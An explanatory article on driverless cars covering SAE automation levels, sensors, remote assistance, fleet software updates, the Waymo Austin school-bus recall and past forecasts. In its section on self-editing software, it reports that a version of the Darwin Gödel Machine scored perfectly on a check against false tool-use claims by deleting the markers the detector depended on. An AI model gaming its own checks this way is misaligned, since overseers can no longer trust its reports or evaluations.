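# Self-driving vehicles and self-improving systems: when driverless cars may become commonplace, and what safety evidence that requires

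## What counts as self-driving, and what counts as commonplace

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which hardware and software do the driving that a person would otherwise do, for all or part of a trip. In the United States, Waymo, a sister company of Google, sells taxi rides in cars with nobody behind the wheel. It had opened to the public in ten American cities by early 2026, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Baidu runs a similar service, Apollo Go, in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. Carmakers also sell private cars that steer, brake and change lanes while the owner watches. People call both kinds of car "self-driving", which causes much of the disagreement over when such cars will arrive.

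Developers keep changing the software after the cars are on the road, which invites comparison with AI systems that improve themselves. A crash can injure people who never agreed to share the street with a computer, so regulators and the public want evidence of safety before the cars become common. Discussing the software changes and the safety evidence requires defining some terms first.

### Who is driving

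SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes the standard vocabulary and wrote the current edition with the standards body ISO. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) advises against the term "self-driving" because some people mean a car with no driver present and others mean a car that does any part of the driving. It instead defines six levels, based on who performs the driving task (steering, controlling speed, watching the road, reacting and choosing manoeuvres) and who takes over when something breaks or the system reaches its limits, which SAE calls the fallback. Neither role includes choosing the destination.

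| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Limits on where and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human | Human | None |
| 1 | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Yes |
| 2 | System | Human | Human | Yes |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when asked | Yes |
| 4 | System | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | System | System | System | None |

A system at level 3, 4 or 5 is an automated driving system, or ADS. The last column concerns the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, places, speeds, weather and times of day in which the system is designed to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

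Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a level 2 system, despite its name. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, it can follow a route, stop at junctions, take roundabouts and join or leave a motorway, on any type of road. But *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, warns that the system does not make the car autonomous and that the driver must be ready to act at any moment. That requirement still applies in version 15, which began reaching American cars in November 2026, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). In China, Tesla sells the product under the more accurate name "Tesla Assisted Driving". It counts as level 2 there too, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026).

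Level 3 is unusual because the car drives itself but the person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, for example, let that person read e-mail in slow motorway traffic. SAE expects a level 3 system to keep driving for at least several seconds after it requests a takeover. Since nobody is watching the road while the system drives, liability passes to the manufacturer, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), and manufacturers tightly limited where and when the systems could be used. Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that in America the Mercedes-Benz equivalent, Drive Pilot, worked only on certain highway sections in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph.

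Few people wanted to pay for level 3. BMW's system cost about €6,000 and worked only up to 60 km/h. Its level 2 replacement costs €1,450 and runs hands-free at up to 130 km/h, provided the driver watches the road, according to TechRider.ro's *De ce renunță BMW și Mercedes la Nivelul 3 de conducere autonomă*. Mercedes has paused Drive Pilot. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW has left level 3 off its revised 7 Series because of low demand, though it continues development. So a higher level is not necessarily better, and does not necessarily arrive later. SAE International stresses this point and notes that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades.

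A Waymo taxi is a level 4 vehicle that drives on open streets, which is far harder than driving on a closed route. It can drive only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed for. The passenger has no duties and may sleep. If a computer fails or the car is about to leave that domain, the automated driving system itself must bring the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, typically a stop at the side of the road with the hazard lights on.

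Tesla's two products show the tradeoff between where a car can drive and whether it needs a driver. FSD works almost everywhere but needs a driver. The company's Robotaxi service operates without one in some places. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, its zones cover only parts of six metropolitan areas, and in Miami they cover mainly West Miami and a strip towards two suburbs. Within the zones, the cars mostly avoid highways. A developer can expand the driving area before removing the driver, or remove the driver first, and the levels of automation don't favour either order.

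A level also doesn't indicate how well a system drives. SAE International describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured." The manufacturer declares how it intends the driver and the system to divide the work, and no set of tests can conclusively confirm the level. A prototype taxi with a safety driver in the seat is still level 4 if its makers designed it to drive alone. A Tesla driver who neglects his part of the work to look at a phone does not turn the car into a level 3 vehicle.

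Level 5 removes the ODD, so the system must cope with every road and condition in its region of the world that a typically skilled human could reasonably handle. SAE does allow a level 5 car to pull over in a white-out snowstorm or stop at a national border for legal reasons. The definition still covers unmapped tracks, barely passable floods and a policeman's improvised hand signals, and no finite testing programme could cover every such case. Level 5 therefore remains an ideal that a manufacturer can aim at and declare, but that nobody can verify. *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* (Litman, 2026), a long-running forecast for transport planners, uses the looser phrase "all normal conditions" and still allows that level 5 may be infeasible for decades. Level 5 matters because only it gives people who cannot drive the full mobility of a driver, whereas a taxi confined to one city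 lets them travel only within that city.

### From sensor to steering wheel

Engineers usually split the driving task into five jobs. Suppose a car is doing 30 mph along a street where a cyclist is approaching a parked van.

1. Sensing collects raw measurements: pixels from a camera, distances from a laser scanner.
2. Perception turns them into a description. There is a cyclist 25 metres ahead, moving at 4 metres per second; the van is stationary; the lane edge is here.
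3. Prediction estimates what happens next. The cyclist will probably swing out around the van, and might brake instead.
4. Planning picks a path and a speed that are acceptable under both possibilities, such as slowing down and staying behind.
5. Control converts the plan into steering angle and brake pressure, and corrects for error as the car responds.

The loop then repeats many times a second. It has to be quick because at 30 mph the car travels nearly 7 metres in half a second. An error in one stage also affects the stages after it. If the perception system mistakes the cyclist for a road sign, the prediction system will probably treat the cyclist as stationary, and the controls will carry out a bad plan even if they work perfectly.

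In a modular design, separate programs do these jobs and pass results along in a form that engineers can read. After a near miss, engineers can check whether the software detected the cyclist. But each handover discards information. If perception reports only "cyclist, 25 metres, 4 metres per second", prediction has to work without the cyclist's glance over the shoulder, which would have shown a human driver what was coming.

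An end-to-end design replaces the chain with a single neural network, a large mathematical function whose parameters come from training on examples of driving. Sensor data go in, driving commands come out, and training adjusts everything in between towards the final result. No engineer has to decide in advance that shoulder glances matter. Tesla describes FSD in these terms, and the approach is still spreading within the product: with version 15, a learned model handles navigation at the start and end of a trip, and Tesla plans to extend it to the whole route, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). (Route choice lies outside SAE's driving task, so the learned part is now growing beyond driving proper.)

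The objection to end-to-end models is that they are opaque. Liu and colleagues call them black boxes whose failures are hard to predict and may come during routine driving as well as in rare situations. Version 15 draws a realistic video of the surroundings on the car's screen, with arrows for planned turns, and Tesla says the same network that drives the car produces it. The video is useful to the person supervising, but it is weaker evidence of what determines the steering than it looks. It is one more output of the network, and a correct picture of a cyclist does not establish that the cyclist had the right influence on the steering. Developers can also combine the two designs by training modules jointly and keeping some readable outputs between them.

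The other big engineering dispute is over sensors. Tesla's FSD models its surroundings using cameras at the front, rear and sides. Cameras are cheap and can detect signs, brake lights and the colour of a traffic signal. They do not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it from the image, which low sun or fog can degrade. American regulators are investigating how FSD behaves in such conditions, according to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

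Lidar works by day or night and measures distance by timing laser pulses. The distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo after 400 nanoseconds means an object is 60 metres away. Radar uses radio waves in a similar way. It gives a coarser picture but works through fog and measures an object's speed directly. Mercedes used cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar for Drive Pilot, and Waymo's taxis use cameras, radar and lidar.

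Supporters of the larger set of sensors argue that different sensors fail in different circumstances, so one can catch what another misses. Opponents point to the cost, the difficulty of reconciling sensors that disagree, and the fact that people drive mostly by sight. The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds, because people also rely on their brains to interpret what they see, and whether software can do this well enough is disputed. At level 2, an attentive driver can compensate when glare blinds a camera, but a car without a driver needs a backup of its own.

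### Help from outside the car

Driverless taxis get help from people in an office. SAE International distinguishes two kinds of help, remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, the automated driving system keeps driving and a person gives it information or advice. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. In another, the assistant sends a new path around roadworks and the car follows it. In remote driving, a person operates the steering or brakes in real time from elsewhere, and SAE does not count this as automation.

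A remote driver needs a fast, constant connection, because with a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car at 30 mph moves almost 3 metres before the picture arrives. A remote assistant can take a minute to identify an empty bag in the road, because the car has stopped and its own system still handles collision avoidance. Remote assistance can therefore work over a poor connection, although the waiting car may block a lane.

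Some critics think a car that gets any such help is not self-driving. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes* (August 2023) that no truly self-driving cars existed yet, because every one had a human on board or watching remotely who could step in. He blamed edge cases, the endless situations that training data do not cover, and pointed to about ten cars that had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their base. He is wrong about the label under SAE's definitions, which class a car that asks for advice but handles its own fallback as level 4, and one that needs a remote person to perform the fallback as level 3. His point about scale is stronger. If every twenty cars need one assistant, a service with a million cars needs 50,000 assistants on duty, and the ratio affects both the price of a ride and the number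 of cars stranded when the network fails.

### Four meanings of "commonplace"

Forecasters who disagree about the date often turn out to be measuring different things. "Commonplace" has at least four meanings:

- a driverless service is available in most large cities;
- driverless cars make up a large share of new cars sold;
- they make up a large share of all cars on the road;
- they account for a large share of all miles driven.

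An invented country illustrates the gap. It has 40 large cities and 100 million cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, and its people buy 6 million new cars annually. Taxi companies run 1,000 driverless cars in each of 30 cities. They bought half of these cars this year, and each covers 60,000 miles a year because it is in use all day. The threshold for "commonplace" is one half on every measure.

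| Yardstick | Driverless | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cities with a service | 30 | 40 | 75% |
| New cars sold this year | 15,000 | 6 million | 0.25% |
| Cars on the road | 30,000 | 100 million | 0.03% |
| Miles driven in the year | 1.8 billion | 1 trillion | 0.18% |

Someone who lives in one of the 30 cities sees driverless cars every day and would rightly call them commonplace. In the same year, a road-safety statistician in the same country could leave them out of the national figures without noticeably changing the results, and that could remain true for a long time.

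The lower three measures can also differ from one another. Taxis cover so many more miles than private cars that about 8 million of them could drive half the country's miles, if total driving stayed the same, while making up less than a tenth of its cars. With private ownership, the fleet lags behind new sales because old cars are replaced slowly. Even if every new car sold from now on were driverless, replacing half the fleet at 6 million cars a year would take more than eight years. Litman expects a longer lag, with half of new vehicles autonomous around 2045 and half of the fleet around 2060.

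"Available in a city" can mean a few districts with no highways, as in Miami, or a car with a safety driver in it, as California requires of Tesla in the San Francisco Bay Area. Level 2 cars don't count towards any of the four yardsticks, however capable they are, because a person is still the driver. That excludes the cars of Tesla's paying FSD customers. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put their number at 1.7 million in December 2026.

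The right measure depends on the question. For a blind person, the first measure matters most, along with the exact boundary of the service zone. Carmakers watch sales. Anyone asking how many deaths the technology could prevent needs the share of miles, because crashes happen while vehicles are being driven.

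## Self-driving and self-improving: how driving software changes after release

SAE's levels describe who drives a car. They don't cover who decides that the driving software should change, or who produces the new behaviour. A car's level of automation is independent of how its software changes. An airport shuttle can run at level 4 for years on its original program, while Tesla keeps replacing the software in FSD, which needs a person at the wheel. A program that rewrites its own code may have nothing to do with driving.

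People confuse self-driving with self-improving because carmakers like to describe their cars as learners. A teenager who has a fright at a junction drives slightly differently the next day, without anyone having to approve the change. A Waymo taxi changes its behaviour when the company installs a new software release. Until then, the taxi can repeat a mistake an hour later, and so can every other car with the same software.

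### Five rungs, from fixed to recursive

The possible answers to "who changes the driver?" form a ladder, and people do less of the work at each step up.

| Rung | What produces the change | Who puts it into use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed software | Nothing, after sale | Nobody | Cruise control in an older car |
| Fleet learning | Engineers retrain the software centrally on data from many cars | Engineers and safety managers | Waymo's taxis, Tesla's FSD |
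| Automated retraining | A pipeline selects data, retrains and tests by itself | A person who approves each release | A spam filter that retrains nightly and waits for approval |
| Online learning | The device adjusts its own parameters in use | Nobody, case by case | A thermostat that picks up its owner's habits |
| Recursive self-improvement | The system changes itself, and each gain helps it find the next | The system, within limits that people set | Small experiments with coding programs |

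Engineers move gradually from fleet learning to automated retraining by automating one task after another, and both methods produce numbered versions that stay fixed long enough to test. The step to online learning is abrupt because the software keeps changing in use, which leaves no fixed version to test. Online learning is still well short of recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself. A thermostat that learns when its owner gets up, for example, does not get better at learning.

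### What happens when "one car learns something"

When Tesla launched its Autopilot driver assistance in October 2015, Elon Musk told reporters that it differed from other carmakers' systems because "when one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fehrenbacher, 2015). He also called each driver an "expert trainer" for the software. Fehrenbacher's article, *How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car*, compared Tesla's cars to the learning thermostat.

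But the process in Fehrenbacher's article differs from the thermostat's. The cars send driving data to Tesla, which uses it to train its algorithms, tests the result and includes it in upcoming software, so on that account the cars themselves do not learn on the road.

At AI Day, a public presentation of Tesla's technology in August 2021, one of the company's engineers said they had not done much continuous learning. They train the system once, fine-tune it a few times and then put it in the car. "We need something stable that we can evaluate extensively," the engineer said, according to a transcript by flyingpenguin, a blog fiercely hostile to Tesla. The blog took the answer as proof that the talk of learning was a scam.

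That goes too far, because a car that learns nothing on the spot can still benefit from what thousands of others recorded. The two statements are compatible if "learns" means "supplies data for a later release". But Musk's sentence does suggest an immediate and certain process, when the real one is slow and can fail at several points. It also leaves out that errors spread the same way, so a mistake in one release reaches all the cars.

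### One turn of the fleet-learning cycle

A cycle starts when something flags an event as worth keeping. Cars record far more than anyone could use, and another thousand hours of empty motorway add little. Tesla therefore uses triggers to collect the particular kinds of scene its engineers are looking for, according to a listener's summary of a 2019 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, in a forum thread opened by kiddz, *Tesla Live Stream*. Touretzky (2022), in *notes from Tesla's AI Day*, explained that Autopilot also keeps computing its own choices while a person drives, and records the moment when the person does something it would not have done. A driverless taxi has no driver whose choices can be compared with the software's, so Waymo has to rely on monitoring its fleet, and on complaints and police citations.

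Next, the developer turns the event into training material by labeling the recording with the right answer, for example "school bus, stopped, arm extended". If the event is rare, engineers can also build it in simulation, where every label is correct because the program placed every object. CleanTechnica's *Observations on Tesla's AI Day* (2021) reported that by 2021 Tesla's simulator had 2,000 miles of hand-built roads and could reconstruct real scenes. The need for simulation grows as the software improves. According to a talk abstract on Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page, failures become harder to find on the road, and harder to reproduce reliably, as end-to-end systems approach human performance.

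Engineers then retrain the network on old and new examples together. Sometimes they change a rule by hand instead, so the fix itself in "fleet learning" need not involve machine learning.

The new version has to pass regression tests, which replay situations that earlier versions handled correctly to check that the new version still handles them. Tesla has also run new models in customers' cars in what it calls shadow mode. The model computes driving decisions but does not control the car, so engineers can compare its choices with what happened.

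Developers release new software in stages, starting with a few cars, so that a fault the tests missed does limited harm. If a fault appears, they can roll back by reinstalling the previous version. This is quick, but it also removes the new release's improvements, and it may not work if other components have changed since. The alternative is a hotfix, a small correction sent out ahead of schedule.

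Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo had to file because American law requires manufacturers to report safety defects, documents one complete cycle from error to fix. The first known error happened on 22 September 2025, and Waymo's field monitoring found it although the police had issued no citation. Engineers identified the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a hotfix outside the normal schedule. After validation, Waymo installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The whole fleet had the fix eight weeks after the first known error, and people made the decision at each step.

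### The Austin school buses

The error concerned school buses. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and Texas law requires drivers to stop and wait until the bus has finished. Waymo's cars generally stopped, but some set off again while the arm was still out.

Waymo traced this to two parts of the software that had each worked acceptably before. An older feature kept the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The change had no obvious connection with school buses, but it meant the software could wrongly classify a car waiting behind or opposite a school bus as blocking the bus. The older feature then moved the car out of the way.

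The matter became public through a video from Atlanta, also dated 22 September. A Waymo car coming out of a side street stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus and down its whole left side, near children who were getting off. Waymo said that the bus was blocking the driveway its car was coming out of and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October based on this one media report. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that there had very probably been other such incidents, because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

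Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, and the school district (Austin ISD) counted the illegal passes by Waymo's cars. On 5 November, the day Waymo began releasing the hotfix, it wrote to the district that it had updated its software. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the reply its lawyers sent on 20 November, alleged 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, including five after Waymo's message. In one, a car drove past a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance.

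Those five passes are weaker evidence against the fix than the district thought. The latest pass known at the time was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the hotfix, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The letter to the district had described the fix as done when it was still being installed.

On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Topka (2025), asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped operating at bus times, had a fix, and would file a recall. Waymo refused to stop operating at those times. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*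 reported that another Waymo car passed a bus on 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, and that Sneed concluded the programming changes had not solved the problem.

Waymo decided on a recall the next day and filed it on 10 December, for 3,067 vehicles. "Recall" here is a legal category. Waymo had already installed the remedy described in the filing, and no car went back to a workshop. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. At least seven of the district's 19 alleged passes therefore either drew no citation or had some other cause.

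In mid-December the district lined up seven buses from different makers in a car park so that Waymo could collect data, which it did for four hours with two cars. "After that, they had another two or three violations," a district official told School Transportation News (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*).

One of the later cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a bus loading pupils on East Oltorf Street and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes, gives this account in its preliminary report, *Automated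 Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Retraining the car on more pictures of school buses would not by itself have corrected the agent's mistake.

By then Austin had counted about two dozen incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Roughly five of these came in the eight weeks after the November letter, or 0.6 a week compared with 1.5 before, though those weeks included the Christmas holidays. The fix probably helped but did not end the behaviour. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reported that the NTSB had added another case, from 25 March, to its investigation. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, judged that the recall had not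 fully fixed the problem and expected the board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

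The incident rate may have fallen even though most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, because the periods are unequal. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the rollout ended, and almost a year has passed since. If there were ten incidents in the nine weeks and twelve in the following year, most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than three-quarters. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual change because NHTSA's filing keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) pointed out. The query is only a set of questions, and NHTSA has not found that the remedy failed.

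Waymo maintains that its cars behave better around school buses than people do, and it may be right. Austin recorded thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. But there are far more human drivers, so a comparison needs the number of times each group met a stopped bus. NHTSA asked Waymo for its count, for every vehicle, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

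The Austin incidents are a mixed result for fleet learning. The process found a fault, and all the cars received a correction within two months. But the cars were passing stopped school buses for more than one reason, and a fleet can learn only what its engineers have correctly diagnosed. Developments Today's *Austin's school-bus incidents have become a test of autonomous learning claims*, which summarises a *Wired* investigation, cites a district police official's remark that people often learn after one citation, while the Waymo system did not appear to.

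### Software that edits itself

Everything in the Austin story happened on the second rung of the ladder. The best-known example of a system near the top is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025. It is a program that solves coding problems, and it can work on itself because it is also code. It consists of a language model and the software that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands.

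Each round begins with one version from an archive of earlier ones. That version examines the records of its own failures, proposes a change to its own code and makes it. The new version then attempts a set of coding problems and joins the archive if it still works. Better versions are more likely to be chosen to start later rounds. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The useful changes were ones a programmer might have suggested, such as improving the editing tools and generating several solutions to choose from.

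The recursion here is real, though small, because a program that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. But the language model never changed, and the researchers chose the problems and the rule for picking parents. When they had the system try to stop itself from falsely claiming it had run tools, one version scored perfectly by deleting the markers their detector depended on. That result is relevant to anyone who would let driving software approve its own updates. In fleet learning, engineers outside the software control the regression tests.

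A loop of this kind accelerates only if each gain leads to a larger one. Suppose the first round improves a system by 10 points and every later round yields *k* times as much as the one before. If *k* is one half, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If *k* is 1, the system gains 10 points every round. If *k* is above 1, the gains grow each round. Driving software has no such loop of its own, because getting better at passing cyclists doesn't help it write better driving software. Any feedback has to come through the engineers and their tools.

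Those tools are improving, and AI developers use them on their own products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Those ratings call for caution because Anthropic used its own models to make them. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration, according to the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's safety document.

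The two findings are compatible, because a system can lead a good deal of the research without doubling its pace. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads had once taken 26% of the time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Doubling the pace would require cutting the total time in half. The estimate is crude, since Claude also assists with work it does not lead, and its own work takes time and supervision. Such tools may help carmakers get better driving software sooner, but that would not necessarily speed up adoption.

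### What evidence carries over to the next version

A safety record applies to the software version that produced it. When a developer replaces that version, the miles it drove are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two behave alike.

Suppose a change affects the car only near stopped school buses, and that one mile in a thousand involves one. If the change takes the risk per mile near buses from *b* to *b′*, the overall risk per mile changes by (*b′* − *b*)/1,000, and the old evidence still applies to the other 999 miles in every thousand. Because the change is bounded in this way, the developer needs new tests only for school buses. If a change might alter behaviour anywhere, the old record is a reason for optimism about the new version, but not much more.

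It is hard to know whether a change is bounded. Waymo's August release altered prediction but not the feature that made way for priority vehicles. That feature received different inputs as a result, yet a list of the parts engineers edited would not have included it.

Ordinary test driving would probably have missed the fault too. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove about 17 million miles between mid-September and the last of the 12 citations, or about 1.4 million miles per citation. A test fleet driving 100,000 miles would most likely not have encountered the fault. Repeatedly testing the car behind a stopped school bus might have revealed it in an afternoon, but only if someone had thought of school buses while changing the prediction software.

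Neural networks have their own kind of regression, called catastrophic forgetting. A network stores everything it has learnt in one shared set of parameters, and training on new examples adjusts those parameters without accounting for old examples outside the batch. Suppose a car has two parameters, one for flashing lights and one for an extended stop arm, and adds them to set its braking force. If both are 1, the car correctly brakes with a force of 2 for a bus showing both signals.

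Now engineers notice that a bus with flashing lights and a folded arm gets only 1 when it should also get 2, and they train on that case alone. Because the arm is folded, training leaves its number at 1 and raises the lights' number to 2. This corrects the new case, but a bus with both signals now gets 3 instead of 2, and braking that hard might cause the car behind to run into the back. Training on both cases together would have set the lights to 2 and the arm to 0, which suits both. This is why developers mix old examples with the new and repeat old tests after every retraining.

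If cars learned online, those tests would have no fixed version to examine. NHTSA's figures for October 2025 are about 2,000 cars and two million miles a week, or 1,000 miles per car. While every car runs the same software, all two million miles count towards the safety record of one version. If each car adjusted its own parameters daily, each version would drive about 140 miles before it changed again.

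The cars could also learn the wrong thing. Five other vehicles passed the school bus on East Oltorf Street that January morning, four of them while the Waymo car stood waiting. A car that learned by copying surrounding traffic would have seen four examples of passing a school bus during that one stop. Adaptation within tight limits would carry less of this risk. For example, a car could correct for tyre wear if engineers had tested it at both ends of the permitted range.

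Regulators already ask about software versions. NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact version involved in each incident. It also asked for every relevant change since March 2020, with the versions before and after, and any change planned for the next 120 days.

The blog flyingpenguin concludes that every software change sets the evidence back, so a company that keeps updating will never prove its cars safe. That assumes almost nothing carries over from one version to the next, which is as implausible as assuming that everything does. The argument would also favour freezing the software, and a frozen system becomes less safe as the world around it changes. Cities repaint junctions, bus makers fit new lights, and legislatures rewrite traffic rules, so the test results for a frozen version gradually stop matching the conditions in which it drives. Freezing also leaves known faults in place. Had Waymo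 frozen its software in October 2025, every car in the fleet would have kept the school-bus error.

A developer can also change where and when the cars drive without changing the software. The Austin school district asked for this when it demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads at bus times. Few changes are more limited in effect, since parked cars can't pass school buses and the existing evidence still applies to the remaining hours. Waymo would have lost fares, and safety might have suffered if passengers had switched to human drivers who pass school buses more often. Waymo refused because it believed human drivers do pass them more often than its cars.

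## What companies, experts and the public have predicted

People predicted driverless cars long before any were for sale. Bazilinskyy, Kyriakidis and colleagues, in *When will most cars be able to drive fully automatically?*, recall that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, writing in the late 1980s, expected a "cybernetic chauffeur" by about 2000. In 2012 he admitted being wrong, though "not all wrong", given what Google's experimental cars could do by then. From about that year, the companies building the cars issued forecasts with dates.

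### Company forecasts and their outcomes

At Google's headquarters on 25 September 2012, California's governor signed a law that let companies test driverless cars with a person at the wheel. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, told the audience that they could "count on one hand" the years before people could experience the technology, according to the Mountain View Voice (2012). He also predicted that such cars would be commercially available within a decade. He said the cars still needed a human to take over in construction zones, and that they drove about 50,000 miles between interventions that mattered for safety, which was not good enough.

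The five years ended in 2017. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, only began removing safety drivers from its cars in 2020, according to *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, a post by strangecosmos, a blogger who no longer believes in Tesla's approach. Brin's ten-year forecast was about right, since people could pay for a ride in a driverless taxi before September 2022. But nobody could buy a driverless car, which is what many listeners would have understood by "commercially available".

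The table sets these two forecasts beside later ones. The carmakers' targets are from Bazilinskyy and colleagues.

| Date | Who | Claim | Yardstick | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 | Brin, Google | People can experience it within five years | Public access to rides | About three years late |
| Sept 2012 | Brin, Google | Commercially available within ten years | A product or service on the market | Roughly right for taxi rides, wrong for private cars |
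| Aug 2013 | Nissan | Fully automated vehicles in 2020 | A model on the market | Missed; Nissan moved the date to 2022 and missed again |
| Sept 2013 | Musk, Tesla | "90 percent of miles driven" within three years | Share of a Tesla's miles | Missed |
| July 2016 | BMW | Fully automated cars in production by 2021 | Production | Missed; the model BMW showed in 2018 still had a steering wheel |
| Aug 2016 | Ford | Fully automated cars for ride sharing in 2021 | A taxi working in limited areas | Missed |
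| Oct 2016 | Musk, Tesla | Los Angeles to New York without a touch by the end of 2017 | One demonstration drive | Missed |
| Apr 2019 | Musk, Tesla | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Number of cars | Missed |
| Jan 2025 | Musk, Tesla | Unsupervised paid rides in Austin in June 2025 | Launch date | Service began on 22 June, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat |
| July 2025 | Musk, Tesla | Driverless rides for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | People within reach of a service | Missed |
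| Jan 2026 | Musk, Tesla | "Dozens of major cities" by the end of 2026 | Cities with a service | By November, only some cities in Texas and Florida |

Musk predicted shorter waits for full autonomy as his deadlines passed. In October 2015 he said it was about three years away, and two months later he said about two. In November 2018 he said it would arrive "next year". In each of 2021, 2022 and 2023, he expected it by the end of that year.

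Within weeks, Musk also made his promise of a million robotaxis easier to keep. In April 2019 he said the cars would be on the road, though not everywhere, because some regulators would not have approved them. In June, according to Just Auto, he told shareholders that Tesla would still need approval "but the capability will be there". That capability is harder for outsiders to verify than the number of taxis carrying passengers.

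Some of Elon Musk's forecasts did come true. In October 2014 he expected Teslas to handle highway driving the following year, and Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015, with the driver supervising. In June 2025 he said that a Tesla would first drive itself from the factory to a customer on June 28, and one made the trip of about 15 miles on time with nobody on board. But both forecasts were about products that Tesla had nearly finished, so they don't help much in judging his forecasts about the whole car industry.

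Ford promised a level 4 taxi for limited areas in 2021, and its chief technical officer thought cars without a steering wheel or pedals would be unlikely to reach private customers before 2025. In 2019 its chief executive said, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," and Ford missed its target. Its forecast was still close for the industry, because Waymo was running level 4 taxis in a limited area in 2021, though they had steering wheels.

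Waymo also made plans that it did not fulfil. In 2018 it announced deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but seven years later its commercial fleet was about 2,000 vehicles. Strangecosmos argues that a company with a working product would have deployed far more. However, the deals gave only maximum numbers, and a small fleet could also mean that each car works but loses money.

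### Forecasts that came close, or were too gloomy

Industry insiders made more accurate forecasts when they were not promoting a product. In the summer of 2019, the market research firm JD Power surveyed them and more than 5,000 consumers about self-driving vehicles. Just Auto reported that the insiders did not expect robotaxis to be ready for widespread public use until 2025. That was close, given that Waymo had opened to the public in ten American cities by early 2026. The insiders also expected that private buyers would not be able to get a fully autonomous car for at least 12 years, or until 2031 at the earliest, so that forecast cannot yet be judged.

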